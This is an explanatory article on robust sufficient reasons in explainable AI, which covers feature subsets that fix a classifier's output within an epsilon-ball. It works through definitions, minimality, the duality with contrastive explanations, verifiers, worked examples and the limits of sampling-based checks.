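# Robust sufficient reasons: feature subsets that fix a classifier's output across an epsilon-ball of inputs

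## What does it mean for part of an input to be sufficient for a classifier's output?

A robust sufficient reason is a set of input features that guarantees a classifier's output when those features are fixed at their values in a given input. The output stays the same however the other features change within a small distance of that input. The concept belongs to explainable AI, the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain to people why a model made a particular prediction. It combines a question from logic (which of the known facts are enough to establish the conclusion?) with one from the study of neural networks (can a tiny change in the input change the prediction?).

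A classifier is a function that assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes. An input's features are its components, such as the pixels of an image, the words of a film review, or the test results in a patient's file. Neural-network classifiers usually compute a score for each class and return the class with the highest score. The output therefore stays the same as long as the same class scores highest, even if the scores change.

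An explanation is local when it concerns one input and its prediction, and global when it concerns the classifier as a whole. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, distinguishes feature attribution, which scores each feature's importance, from feature selection, which picks a set of features that explains the prediction. Sufficient reasons are a local form of feature selection. A set of features is sufficient if, while they are held fixed, changing the other features cannot change the output.

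*Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) gives a medical example in which a patient tests positive on three tests, labelled S, B and U, and the classifier returns "yes". The positive S is sufficient for this output on its own, and so are the positive B and U together. If S stays positive, the output is "yes" whatever the other two results are. The positive B alone is not sufficient, because the output changes to "no" if S and U are both negative.

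### What may the other features do?

A test for sufficiency must specify which changes to the other features count. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, sort earlier methods into three categories: baseline, probabilistic and robust. Their robust category includes methods that let the other features vary without limit and methods that keep them near the original input. These two kinds behave very differently, so they should be treated separately, which makes four categories in total.

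Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the input, $f(\mathbf{x})$ the class the classifier assigns to it, $A$ the set of fixed features and $\bar A$ the set of remaining, free features. The mixed input $(\mathbf{x}_A; \mathbf{z}_{\bar A})$ takes its values on $A$ from $\mathbf{x}$ and its values on $\bar A$ from a second input $\mathbf{z}$.

In the baseline version, the free features take the values of one chosen input $\mathbf{z}$, such as an all-black image:

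$$f(\mathbf{x}_A; \mathbf{z}_{\bar A}) = f(\mathbf{x})$$

Checking whether the subset is sufficient takes only one run of the model, but the result depends heavily on the choice of baseline $\mathbf{z}$. Bassan and colleagues consider a baseline natural when it already has a meaning for the model, as with the mask token that replaces hidden words when some language models are trained.

A probabilistic sufficient reason keeps the output with at least a stated probability when the free features come from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$:

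$$\Pr_{\mathbf{z} \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[f(\mathbf{z}) = f(\mathbf{x}) \mid \mathbf{z}_A = \mathbf{x}_A\right] \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the tolerated chance of a changed output. Anchors, a well-known explanation tool from 2018, looks for feature sets of this kind.

An unrestricted sufficient reason has to withstand every value that the free features can take:

$$f(\mathbf{x}_A; \mathbf{z}_{\bar A}) = f(\mathbf{x}) \quad \text{for every } \mathbf{z} \text{ in the input space}$$

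A robust sufficient reason carries the same guarantee over a smaller region, the epsilon-ball, which contains all inputs whose distance from $\mathbf{x}$ is at most $\epsilon$:

$$f(\mathbf{x}_A; \mathbf{z}_{\bar A}) = f(\mathbf{x}) \quad \text{for every } \mathbf{z} \text{ with } \|\mathbf{z} - \mathbf{x}\|_p \le \epsilon$$

The patient with three positive tests gets a different explanation under each rule. With an all-negative baseline, fixing S alone is enough, but fixing B alone is not. With an all-positive baseline, nothing needs fixing, because replacing results with baseline values leaves the input unchanged. Under the probabilistic rule, if B is fixed and S and U are each independently positive half the time, the output is "yes" 75% of the time. If S and U are each positive 90% of the time, the output is "yes" 99% of the time. Whether B alone counts as an explanation can therefore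 depend on the distribution, which is not part of the classifier. If the other tests may take any value, the fixed features must include S or both B and U. If at most one of the three results may change, no feature has to be fixed, because no single change turns the output to "no".

Features that are sufficient under a baseline test may not be sufficient when the other features can take any value. In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) studied a classifier that predicts the party of a member of the US House of Representatives from 16 recorded votes. For one Republican with seven yes-votes, three of those seven were enough to keep the prediction when every other vote was set to "no". This is a baseline test with "no" as the baseline. When the other votes could take any value, the shortest sufficient set had nine votes, four yes and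 five no, so the three yes-votes alone did not guarantee the prediction.

When features have finitely many values, all equally likely, the strict rule is equivalent to the probabilistic rule with the required probability set to one. Marques-Silva writes unrestricted sufficiency this way, as the condition that the output stays the same with probability one. On continuous inputs the two rules differ, because an isolated input that changes the output has probability zero but still breaks a guarantee over every input. Bassan and colleagues connect the strict rule with safety-critical systems, where the existence of any such input may matter.

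### Minimal sets, smallest sets and counterexamples

The set of all features is always sufficient, because nothing is left to change, but it explains nothing, so researchers look for smaller sets. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature breaks the guarantee. It is smallest if no sufficient set has fewer features. In the medical example, both {S} and {B, U} are minimal, but only {S} is smallest. A smallest set is always minimal, but a minimal set is often not smallest. For the Republican above, Shih and colleagues counted 30 minimal sets under the any-value rule, and only two of them were of the smallest size, nine votes. Across all of that classifier's decisions, they found 506 minimal sets, each with nine to 13 votes.

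Authors do not always distinguish "smallest" from "minimal". Shih and colleagues introduce their explanations as the "smallest subset" that makes the other features irrelevant, but their formal definition requires only a minimal one. The difference matters in practice because a smallest set is generally much harder to compute.

A claim of sufficiency is false if even one allowed input matches the original on the fixed features but gets a different output. For the claim that B alone is sufficient, the patient with a positive B and negative S and U is such a counterexample. But this patient differs from the original in two results, so they don't count if the rule for allowed inputs lets only one result change.

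A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose change, within the allowed inputs, can alter the output. It explains why the classifier did not choose another class, whereas a sufficient reason explains why it chose this one. When the test results may take any value, the contrastive explanations for the patient are {S, B} and {S, U}, because making both results in either pair negative produces a "no". A sufficient set must contain at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, since otherwise a whole pair would be free to change. The minimal sets that meet this condition are {S} and {B, U}, the same minimal sufficient sets as before. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, show that this correspondence, already known for unrestricted explanations, also holds inside an epsilon-ball.

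### Distance, adversarial examples and verifiers

The ball needs a measure of distance, and the usual choice is an $l_p$ norm. For a vector of changes $\mathbf{d} = \mathbf{z} - \mathbf{x}$ with $m$ components and $p \ge 1$,

$$\|\mathbf{d}\|_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} |d_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$, this is the sum of the absolute changes, also known as Manhattan distance. With $p = 2$, it is Euclidean distance. As $p$ grows without limit, it approaches the largest single change, which is the $l_\infty$ norm, or Chebyshev distance. The $l_0$ "norm" (not strictly a norm) counts how many features changed, whatever the amount. If one pixel changes by 0.3, a second by 0.4 and no other pixel changes, the $l_1$ distance is 0.7, the $l_2$ distance is 0.5, the $l_\infty$ distance is 0.4 and the $l_0$ distance is 2. The earlier rule that at most one test result may change defines an $l_0$ ball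 of radius 1.

An adversarial example is an input within distance $\epsilon$ of the original that the classifier puts in a different class. A classifier is locally robust at $\mathbf{x}$, for a given norm and radius, if no adversarial example exists there. Local robustness allows all features to change at once, whereas a robust sufficient reason holds some fixed, so a counterexample to a robust sufficient reason is an adversarial example that leaves those features unchanged. Researchers can therefore compute these explanations with existing programs for checking robustness.

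Such a program is a verifier. Given a network and a region of inputs, it tries to prove that the region contains no counterexample, or to find one. Testing many inputs cannot replace the proof, because a ball in a continuous space contains infinitely many points. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if it always reaches an answer. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) point out in *VERIX* that an explanation's guarantee depends on the verifier being sound, but not on it being complete. If an incomplete verifier returns "unknown" for a feature, that feature has to stay fixed, so the explanation may be larger than necessary.

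### Where the idea and its names come from

The idea comes from Boolean logic, where a prime implicant of a formula is a combination of variable values that makes the formula true and from which no value can be dropped. Shih and colleagues applied it to classifiers in 2018. They converted Bayesian network classifiers into decision diagrams, which are flowcharts of yes/no questions that give the same output as the original classifier on every input. From these diagrams they extracted prime-implicant explanations, or PI-explanations.

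Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, published at the AAAI conference in 2019, found the same kind of set using abduction, which is reasoning from an observation back to hypotheses that would entail it. They wrote the model as a set of constraints, treated the prediction as the observation and the feature values as the hypotheses, and used a constraint solver to check which hypotheses were enough to entail the prediction. The resulting set is called an abductive explanation. The method applies to any model that can be written as constraints, and they applied it to small neural networks. Marques-Silva regards the two perspectives as equivalent.

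Darwiche and Hirth (2020) adopted the name "sufficient reason" for PI-explanations in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*. A sufficient reason is local because it must consist of values that the input actually has. In their college-admissions example, the same classifier admits Greg and Susan, but the two have no sufficient reason in common. Greg passed the entrance exam, had applied before and had work experience, but his grades were low. His admission has two sufficient reasons: the exam together with the earlier application, and the exam together with the work experience. Susan was a first-time applicant with no work experience, and the only sufficient reason for her admission is the exam together with her high grades.

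All three works let the free features take any value. La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, restricted the range because on text the unrestricted test often leaves the whole input as the only sufficient set. Their classifiers judge whether a text's sentiment is positive or negative, and represent each word as a vector of numbers. A left-out word may move within a ball around its vector, or within a box that encloses the vectors of the nearest words. Wu and colleagues used the ball for images, with continuous changes of pixel values, in their VeriX system. Huang and Marques-Silva then stated the definition for any $l_p$ norm and named it distance-restricted explanation. They present the bounded definition as a new generalisation, though La Malfa and colleagues had published a version for text two years earlier. Huang and Marques-Silva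 added the general treatment and the explicit tie to robustness tools. Part of the field has adopted the newer name, and *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) applies it to contrastive explanations, including the smallest ones.

| Work | Name for the set | What the free features may do | Condition on size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shih and colleagues | PI-explanation | take any value | minimal |
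| Ignatiev and colleagues | abductive explanation | take any value | minimal or smallest, as specified |
| Darwiche and Hirth | sufficient reason | take any value | minimal |
| La Malfa and colleagues | optimal robust explanation | move within a ball or box around each word | lowest cost |
| Wu and colleagues | optimal robust explanation | move within an epsilon-ball | minimal |
| Huang and Marques-Silva | distance-restricted abductive explanation | move within an epsilon-ball | minimal |
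| Bassan and colleagues | robust sufficient reason | move within an epsilon-ball | none |

"Verified explanation" is another name for the bounded kind. It resembles the name VeriX, short for "verified explainability", and "verified" refers to the verifier that checks the set.

The last column of the table is the easiest to misread, because papers differ on whether a sufficient reason must be minimal. Darwiche and Hirth define it as minimal, while Bassan and colleagues apply the term to any set that passes the test, however large. Huang and Marques-Silva call a set that passes without being minimal a "weak" abductive explanation. One advantage of the looser usage is that it keeps the guarantee separate from the size of the set.

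"Optimal" is even more confusing, because two groups apply it to robust explanations but mean different things. La Malfa and colleagues give every word a positive cost and call a robust explanation optimal if its total cost is the lowest possible. When all words cost the same, that is a smallest set. In VeriX, Wu and colleagues call an explanation optimal if no feature can be dropped from it. They acknowledge that this optimality is local, and that finding a smallest set often takes too much computation for large models. An "optimal" explanation from VeriX may therefore be considerably larger than the smallest one for the same image.

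The two groups also define the ball differently. In the VeriX definition, one radius limits the combined change to all the free features, while La Malfa and colleagues give each left-out word its own ball. This makes no difference under the $l_\infty$ norm, but under $l_2$ many words can each move by the full $\epsilon$, leaving the whole text much further than $\epsilon$ from the original.

Finally, "robust" describes the output, not the explanation. The output withstands changes to the free features around one particular input, but a neighbouring input may have a different explanation. For the patient with three positive tests, no feature needs fixing if only one result can change. If the patient's S result had been negative, the output would still have been "yes", but B and U would both have to be fixed, because changing either one would then produce a "no".

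## How does limiting the test to an epsilon-ball change which features are sufficient?

The robust test differs from the unrestricted test by a single condition. Huang and Marques-Silva write the robust test as a logical formula, in which $\mathbb{F}$ is the input space and $A$ the set of fixed features:

$$\forall \mathbf{z} \in \mathbb{F}: \quad \left(\mathbf{z}_A = \mathbf{x}_A \;\wedge\; \|\mathbf{z} - \mathbf{x}\|_p \le \epsilon\right) \;\rightarrow\; f(\mathbf{z}) = f(\mathbf{x})$$

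Both tests require the classifier to give the same output on inputs that agree with $\mathbf{x}$ on the chosen features. The unrestricted test covers all such inputs, while the robust test covers only those within $\epsilon$ of $\mathbf{x}$. The robust test is therefore easier to satisfy, so more sets of features pass.

The limit works in the opposite direction for contrastive explanations, because their definition starts with "there exists". A set $Y$ can change the output within the ball if

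$$\exists \mathbf{z} \in \mathbb{F}: \quad \mathbf{z}_{\bar Y} = \mathbf{x}_{\bar Y} \;\wedge\; \|\mathbf{z} - \mathbf{x}\|_p \le \epsilon \;\wedge\; f(\mathbf{z}) \ne f(\mathbf{x})$$

Limiting the test to an $\epsilon$-ball around $\mathbf{x}$ makes more sets of features sufficient. A set $A$ is sufficient exactly when changing the free features $\bar A$ cannot change the output, and there are fewer sets of features whose changes can do so when the input must stay in the ball.

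### A ball over all features or only the free ones?

Papers write the distance condition in different ways. Bassan and colleagues pick any $\mathbf{z}$ in the ball over all the features, then copy only its free features into $\mathbf{x}$. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) defines the ball over the free features alone, which tests the same inputs.

To see why, take any $\mathbf{z}$ in the full ball and let $\mathbf{d} = \mathbf{z} - \mathbf{x}$. The mixed input $(\mathbf{x}_A; \mathbf{z}_{\bar A})$ differs from $\mathbf{x}$ by the same vector, but with zeros for the features in $A$. Replacing a component with zero removes a non-negative term from the norm, so the distance cannot rise:

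$$\|(\mathbf{x}_A; \mathbf{z}_{\bar A}) - \mathbf{x}\|_p = \left(\sum_{i \in \bar A} |d_i|^p\right)^{1/p} \le \left(\sum_{i} |d_i|^p\right)^{1/p} \le \epsilon$$

The mixed input therefore lies in the ball over the free features. Conversely, any input that differs from $\mathbf{x}$ only in the free features, by at most $\epsilon$, lies in the full ball, and copying its free features into $\mathbf{x}$ reproduces that input.

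The argument also works for $l_\infty$ and $l_0$, but not for every measure of distance. Suppose two features usually rise and fall together, and someone measures distance as $\sqrt{d_1^2 + d_2^2 - 1.8\,d_1 d_2}$ to reflect this. Raising both features by 1 then gives a distance of about 0.45, while raising only one gives a distance of 1. Dropping a coordinate can therefore increase this distance, so the two versions of the definition would no longer be equivalent.

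The range of the inputs matters more in practice. Huang and Marques-Silva consider only inputs in $\mathbb{F}$, so if brightness runs from 0 to 1, a pixel stays within those limits. Bassan and colleagues let $\mathbf{z}$ be any vector of real numbers, so at radius 0.1 a pixel at 0.95 could reach 1.05. This makes the test stricter. Any set that passes it also passes on valid images, but the explanation may need extra features only because of impossible images. The properties below assume that all inputs come from $\mathbb{F}$.

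### A classifier with three features

Huang and Marques-Silva illustrate the definition with a small classifier with three real-valued features. It returns 1 if $0 < x_1 < 2$ and $4x_1 \ge x_2 + x_3$, and 0 otherwise. The input $(1, 1, 1)$ gets a 1, because 1 lies between 0 and 2, and 4 is at least 2. They find the explanation for an $l_1$ ball of radius 1, but one can find it for every radius.

Let $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ be the changes to the three features. The output remains 1 as long as

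$$-1 < d_1 < 1 \quad \text{and} \quad d_2 + d_3 - 4d_1 \le 2$$

Under the $l_1$ norm, the sizes of the three changes add up to at most $\epsilon$. Lowering $x_1$ raises the left side of the second inequality four times as fast as raising $x_2$ or $x_3$, so the most efficient way to change the output is to lower $x_1$ alone. Lowering it by $\epsilon$ makes the left side $4\epsilon$, which exceeds 2 once $\epsilon$ exceeds 0.5. At exactly 0.5, the left side equals 2 and the output is still 1. There is therefore no counterexample for any radius up to and including 0.5, and the empty set is sufficient.

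When $\epsilon$ is above 0.5, changing $x_1$ alone can change the output, so every sufficient set must include it. If $x_1$ is fixed, the other two features can raise the left side by at most $\epsilon$. This can't change the output until $\epsilon$ exceeds 2, so $\{x_1\}$ is the only minimal reason between 0.5 and 2. Beyond 2, raising $x_2$ alone to slightly more than 3 changes the output to 0, and the same is true of $x_3$. Every feature can then change the output on its own, so all three must stay fixed.

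| Radius in the $l_1$ norm | Minimal robust sufficient reason | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.5 | $\emptyset$ | none |
| above 0.5, up to 2 | $\{x_1\}$ | $\{x_1\}$ |
| above 2 | $\{x_1, x_2, x_3\}$ | $\{x_1\}$, $\{x_2\}$, $\{x_3\}$ |
| no limit | $\{x_1, x_2, x_3\}$ | $\{x_1\}$, $\{x_2\}$, $\{x_3\}$ |

The unrestricted explanation is correct but just lists every feature. For radii between 0.5 and 2, the robust explanation identifies the feature the output is most sensitive to.

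### Larger sets and smaller balls

Adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient. If $B$ contains a sufficient set $A$, every input that agrees with $\mathbf{x}$ on $B$ also agrees with it on $A$, so any counterexample to $B$ would also be a counterexample to $A$. This argument doesn't depend on the shape of the ball, so the property holds for any region of allowed inputs around $\mathbf{x}$. *FAME* (2026), which presents a method for explaining neural networks, defines its explanations over a general region of this kind.

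This property also makes two definitions of "minimal" equivalent. Huang and Marques-Silva call a sufficient set minimal if none of its proper subsets is sufficient, while *FAME* requires only that no single feature can be removed without losing sufficiency. If a smaller subset were sufficient, we could add back all but one of the missing features, and the result would still be sufficient. So we only need to test removing each feature on its own, because checking every subset would be infeasible for an image with hundreds of pixels.

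Under baseline sufficiency, adding a feature to a sufficient set can make it insufficient. For example, suppose a classifier with two yes/no features returns 1 when they are equal, the input is $(1, 1)$, and the baseline is $(0, 0)$. With nothing fixed, the test replaces both values and the output is still 1, so the empty set is sufficient. With only the first feature fixed, the test input is $(1, 0)$ and the output changes, so that feature alone is not sufficient.

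A set of features that is sufficient at one radius is sufficient at every smaller radius, because the smaller ball contains no new inputs. A set's limiting radius is the distance to the nearest counterexample that leaves its features unchanged. For the three-feature classifier under $l_1$, the limit is 0.5 for every set without $x_1$ and 2 for $\{x_1\}$, $\{x_1, x_2\}$ and $\{x_1, x_3\}$. The full set has no limit. Fixing $x_2$ in addition to $x_1$ does not raise the limit, because $x_3$ can still change by the full radius.

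Every unrestricted sufficient reason is also a robust one at any radius, since limiting the distance only removes inputs from the test. But it may not remain minimal. For the same classifier, $\{x_1, x_2, x_3\}$ is minimal without a distance limit, but at radius 1 two of its features are unnecessary. An unrestricted reason always contains a minimal robust reason, because we can keep removing features until any further removal would break the guarantee.

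Once the ball covers the whole input space, the distance condition excludes no inputs and the two tests are the same. For an image with brightness values from 0 to 1, an $l_\infty$ radius of 1 is large enough. An $l_2$ ball may need a radius of $\sqrt{m}$ for $m$ pixels, because all of them can change by 1 at once. If a feature can be any real number, no finite radius covers the space under any $l_p$ norm with $p \ge 1$.

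With $l_0$, which counts the changed features, a ball whose radius equals the number of features includes every input. Huang and Marques-Silva point this out, as do Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*. For the patient with three positive tests, a radius of 3 gives the same explanations as having no limit on the inputs. A radius of 2 already gives these explanations, $\{S\}$ and $\{B, U\}$, because changing two results can turn the output to "no".

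The explanation for an epsilon-ball can match the unrestricted explanation long before the ball covers the whole input space. Izza and Marques-Silva describe a classifier with two real-valued features and the input $(0, 1)$, which gets class 0. As long as $x_1$ is at most 1, the class depends only on $x_1$ and switches at about 0.695. At radius 0.5, the minimal reason is the empty set. At 0.7, it is $\{x_1\}$, which is also the unrestricted explanation, and it stays the same at every larger radius. In this example, the distance limit only determines whether any feature has to be fixed.

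### Duality with contrastive explanations

Huang and Marques-Silva relate sufficient reasons to contrastive explanations through hitting sets. A hitting set shares at least one element with every set in a collection, and it is minimal if removing any element would leave one of the sets unhit. For a given input, norm and radius, the minimal robust sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa.

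Suppose a set $A$ of fixed features misses some contrastive explanation $Y$. Every feature in $Y$ is then free, and changing those features can alter the output, so $A$ is not sufficient. Conversely, if $A$ is not sufficient, some counterexample alters the output by changing only features outside $A$. Those changed features include at least one contrastive explanation, which $A$ misses. A set is therefore sufficient exactly when it hits every contrastive explanation, so the minimal sufficient sets are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations. The reverse statement follows from the same reasoning with the roles exchanged.

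For the three-feature classifier, at radii above 2, the contrastive explanations are $\{x_1\}$, $\{x_2\}$ and $\{x_3\}$, so hitting all three requires fixing every feature. A program that has found explanations of one kind can use this relation to search for the other kind.

The duality still holds for the epsilon-ball because adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) proves more generally that the duality holds if and only if the test for sufficiency has this property. The baseline test lacks it, and the duality fails for a classifier that checks whether two features are equal. Replacing either feature alone changes the output, so the contrastive explanations are the two single-feature sets. Their only minimal hitting set contains both features, but the minimal sufficient set is empty.

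If the ball contains no adversarial example, changing features within it never changes the output, so there are no contrastive explanations. *Distance-Restricted Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) shows that the duality still holds. The only minimal reason is the empty set, which trivially hits every member of an empty collection. Izza and Marques-Silva had earlier written that the contrastive explanation here is the empty set. That can't be literally right, because it would mean that the output can change when no feature changes.

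### The number of minimal reasons can rise or fall

Enlarging the ball adds counterexamples but can reduce the number of minimal reasons. An example in Huang and Marques-Silva's paper shows this, although they remark in the same paper that the number never falls as the radius grows.

The classifier in that example has two features and assigns class 1 to the input $(1, 1)$. It assigns class 0 to $(0.5, 0.5)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$. In an $l_\infty$ ball of radius 0.5, the only counterexample is $(0.5, 0.5)$, so both features must change together to alter the output. The only contrastive explanation is therefore $\{x_1, x_2\}$. Fixing either feature blocks it, so there are two minimal reasons, $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2\}$. At radius 1, the ball also includes $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$, so changing either feature alone can change the output. Both features must then be fixed, so there is only one minimal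 reason, $\{x_1, x_2\}$.

Izza and colleagues correct the claim. They also complete the example by stating that each feature can only be 0, 0.5 or 1 and that all other inputs get class 1. Their proposition is about sets that need not be minimal. If such a set is sufficient at one radius, it is also sufficient at any smaller radius, and if it can change the output at one radius, it can also change it at any larger radius. They note that no similar relation holds between the minimal sets at different radii.

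The corrected version still has one error. The sentence that introduces the proposition describes the number of sufficient sets, minimal or not, as non-decreasing with the radius, but the proposition implies that this number is non-increasing. In the two-feature example, three sets are sufficient at radius 0.5 ($\{x_1\}$, $\{x_2\}$ and $\{x_1, x_2\}$), but only $\{x_1, x_2\}$ is sufficient at radius 1. The number of sets that can change the output does increase, from one to three.

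The number of minimal reasons for the same input can also rise and fall repeatedly as $\epsilon$ grows. The three-feature classifier shows this when we replace the $l_1$ norm with $l_\infty$, which limits each feature separately, so each free feature can change by the full $\epsilon$. In the inequality $d_2 + d_3 - 4d_1 \le 2$, a free $x_1$ can add $4\epsilon$ to the left side, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ can each add $\epsilon$. With all three free, the total is $6\epsilon$, which exceeds 2 when $\epsilon > 1/3$. Repeating the calculation for every set of free features gives the following results.

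| Radius in the $l_\infty$ norm | Minimal robust sufficient reasons | Number |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1/3 | $\emptyset$ | 1 |
| above 1/3, up to 0.4 | $\{x_1\}$, $\{x_2\}$, $\{x_3\}$ | 3 |
| above 0.4, up to 0.5 | $\{x_1\}$, $\{x_2, x_3\}$ | 2 |
| above 0.5, up to 1 | $\{x_1\}$ | 1 |
| above 1, up to 2 | $\{x_1, x_2\}$, $\{x_1, x_3\}$ | 2 |
| above 2 | $\{x_1, x_2, x_3\}$ | 1 |

The size of the smallest sufficient reason never falls as the radius grows, because a reason that is sufficient at a large radius is also sufficient at a smaller one. The size of a minimal set that is not the smallest can fall. For example, an algorithm could return $\{x_2, x_3\}$ at radius 0.45, but at 0.8 it could return only $\{x_1\}$, which has fewer features.

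The shortest explanation at one radius may not be sufficient at a larger one. Izza and colleagues show this with another classifier on three features, again with the input $(1, 1, 1)$ and the $l_1$ norm. The classifier returns 0 for only four inputs: $(0.5, 0.5, 1)$, $(1, 0.5, 0.5)$, $(-0.5, 1, 1)$ and $(1, 1, -0.5)$. At radius 1, the ball contains only the first two. Both differ from $(1, 1, 1)$ in $x_2$, so fixing $x_2$ is enough to preserve the output, and so is fixing $x_1$ and $x_3$ together. At radius 1.5, the ball contains all four, and changing $x_1$ alone or $x_3$ alone can alter the output. $\{x_2\}$ is therefore no longer sufficient, and $\{x_1, x_3\}$ is the only minimal reason.

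Since these four inputs are the only ones with a different output, $\{x_1, x_3\}$ is also the only minimal unrestricted reason. So a robust sufficient reason is not always a subset of a minimal unrestricted one. Here $x_2$ alone is a sufficient reason at radius 1, but it appears in no minimal reason when the other features can take any value.

### Empty reasons, full reasons and inputs outside the ball

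If the empty set is a robust sufficient reason, no allowed change alters the output, so the classifier is locally robust at that radius and no feature needs fixing. The classifier can still depend on the features. At $l_1$ radius 0.5, the first three-feature classifier has an empty reason, even though its output depends on all three features. An empty reason may result from a small radius, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how the radius was chosen.

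At the other extreme, a minimal reason may contain every feature. Each feature can then change the output on its own while the others stay fixed. This is a stronger condition than every feature mattering, because if two features could change the output only by changing together, fixing one would be enough and the other could be left out of the reason.

Limiting the test to the ball mainly loses any claim about inputs outside it. At radius 2, $\{x_1\}$ is a correct robust sufficient reason for the input $(1, 1, 1)$. The input $(1, 3.5, 1)$ has the same value of $x_1$ but gets a 0, because 4 is less than 4.5. It is 2.5 away, so it doesn't contradict the robust claim, but anyone who read the explanation as "the output is 1 because $x_1$ is 1" would expect the wrong output.

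An unrestricted reason works as a general rule. In the college-admissions example, every applicant with the same values as Greg for exam result and earlier application is admitted, whatever their grades or work experience. A robust reason supports such a rule only within the ball around the original input.

A robust sufficient reason for one input is also sufficient, at a smaller radius, for nearby inputs with the same values on the fixed features. Suppose $A$ is a robust sufficient reason for $\mathbf{x}$ at radius $\epsilon$, and another input $\mathbf{y}$ has the same values on $A$ and lies at distance $\delta < \epsilon$ from $\mathbf{x}$. Then $\mathbf{y}$ gets the same class, and $A$ is sufficient for $\mathbf{y}$ at radius $\epsilon - \delta$, because any input that close to $\mathbf{y}$ is within $\epsilon$ of $\mathbf{x}$. For example, $\{x_1\}$ is sufficient for $(1, 1, 1)$ at $l_1$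 radius 2, so it is sufficient for $(1, 1.5, 1)$ at radius 1.5. The guaranteed radius shrinks to zero at the edge of the original ball, and there is no guarantee for an input that differs from $\mathbf{x}$ on any feature in $A$, however close it is.

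## Why might safety-critical systems need a guarantee over every perturbation?

The argument for strict guarantees is that a single wrong decision can do serious harm. If one misread traffic sign can cause a crash, a set of features that usually fixes the output is not enough, because the crash can happen in a case where it doesn't. An explanation that omits a feature the output depends on can also mislead the people who check the system, since they would have no reason to examine that feature.

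Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022), in *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, illustrate the second problem with a fictional story about two friends who apply to the same bank for a loan. The bank refuses Clive, and the explanation lists his age range (30 to 45) and income range (50,000 to 70,000). It approves Bessie, and her explanation lists the same two ranges. The two ranges cannot be the reason for either decision, because they go with both outcomes. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev also cite experiments in which popular explanation tools produced this kind of contradiction up to 99.7% of the time for some datasets and models.

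An unrestricted sufficient reason rules out the contradiction. If Clive's age and income ranges guaranteed a refusal regardless of his other features, the bank would have refused Bessie too.

A robust sufficient reason offers less protection than an unrestricted one. Suppose the same set $A$ is a robust sufficient reason at radius $\epsilon$ for two inputs that agree on $A$ but get different classes. If the inputs were at most $2\epsilon$ apart, the point halfway between them would lie within $\epsilon$ of both and would need to have both classes. So the inputs must be more than $2\epsilon$ apart, provided the halfway point is a possible input. Bessie and Clive could still receive identical explanations if their savings or job histories differed enough, so their story supports the unrestricted guarantee better than the robust one.

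Wu and colleagues give the example of a dermatologist using a diagnosis model whose explanation lists only the patient's skin lesions, such as plaques, pustules and ulcers. But the model gives different diagnoses to patients with similar lesions and different skin tones, so the explanation is wrong and may hide a bias in the model. A strict test could show that the lesions alone are not sufficient by finding a counterexample with the same lesions and another skin tone. Wu and colleagues suggest that skin tone would then appear in the explanation, where the dermatologist could see it.

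This example is hypothetical, and Wu and colleagues leave fairness to future work. Whether a robust test would catch the bias depends on the size of the ball. For handwritten digits, Wu and colleagues let each free pixel change by up to 5% of the brightness range. A ball of that size around a photograph of pale skin would almost certainly contain no photograph of dark skin. A robust sufficient reason could then leave out the pixels that show skin tone and still be correct within the ball, even though the model treats the two groups differently.

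A single strict explanation may also not be enough to rule out bias. In the medical example with three tests, $\{S\}$ is a minimal reason that leaves out B, but B belongs to the other minimal reason, $\{B, U\}$. For a refused loan, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev therefore ask whether gender appears in any minimal explanation, not just the one the program returned. Checking this is possible in polynomial time for decision trees but much harder for some other classifiers.

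### How sampling misses rare failures

Testing random inputs is a cheap alternative to a proof. Suppose a classifier has ten free features, each of which can move up or down by at most $\epsilon$, and the output changes only if all ten are in the upper half of their ranges. If a program draws each feature independently and uniformly, the chance that one draw finds the failure is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \tfrac{1}{1024}$$

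The chance that 1,000 draws all miss it is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{1024}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.38$$

With twenty such features, 1,000 draws almost always miss it.

| Features that must all be in the upper half | Chance of failure per draw | Chance that 1,000 draws miss it | Draws needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 32 | almost 0 | 95 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 38% | 3,067 |
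| 20 | 1 in about 1 million | 99.9% | about 3.1 million |
| 30 | 1 in about 1.1 billion | over 99.999% | about 3.2 billion |

A small image has hundreds of pixels, so a failure could plausibly depend on twenty or thirty of them. Given enough time, a sound and complete verifier would find that failure, however small the failing region is.

A clean sample does prove something, though. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, give a formula for how many draws a statistical guarantee needs. If the true failure rate is above $q$, the chance that $N$ independent draws all keep the output is at most $(1-q)^N$. To make this chance no greater than $c$, one needs

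$$N \ge \frac{\ln c}{\ln(1-q)}$$

With $c$ at 5%, 299 clean draws are enough to support a failure rate below 1%, and 2,995 are enough for 0.1%. These numbers don't depend on the size of the network or the number of features. For the ten-feature classifier, 1,000 clean draws would support the true claim that the output changes less than about 0.3% of the time, but would not show that the fixed features are sufficient in the strict sense. Jin and colleagues present the formula as a way to certify the strict version of their guarantee, but it only bounds how often failures occur.

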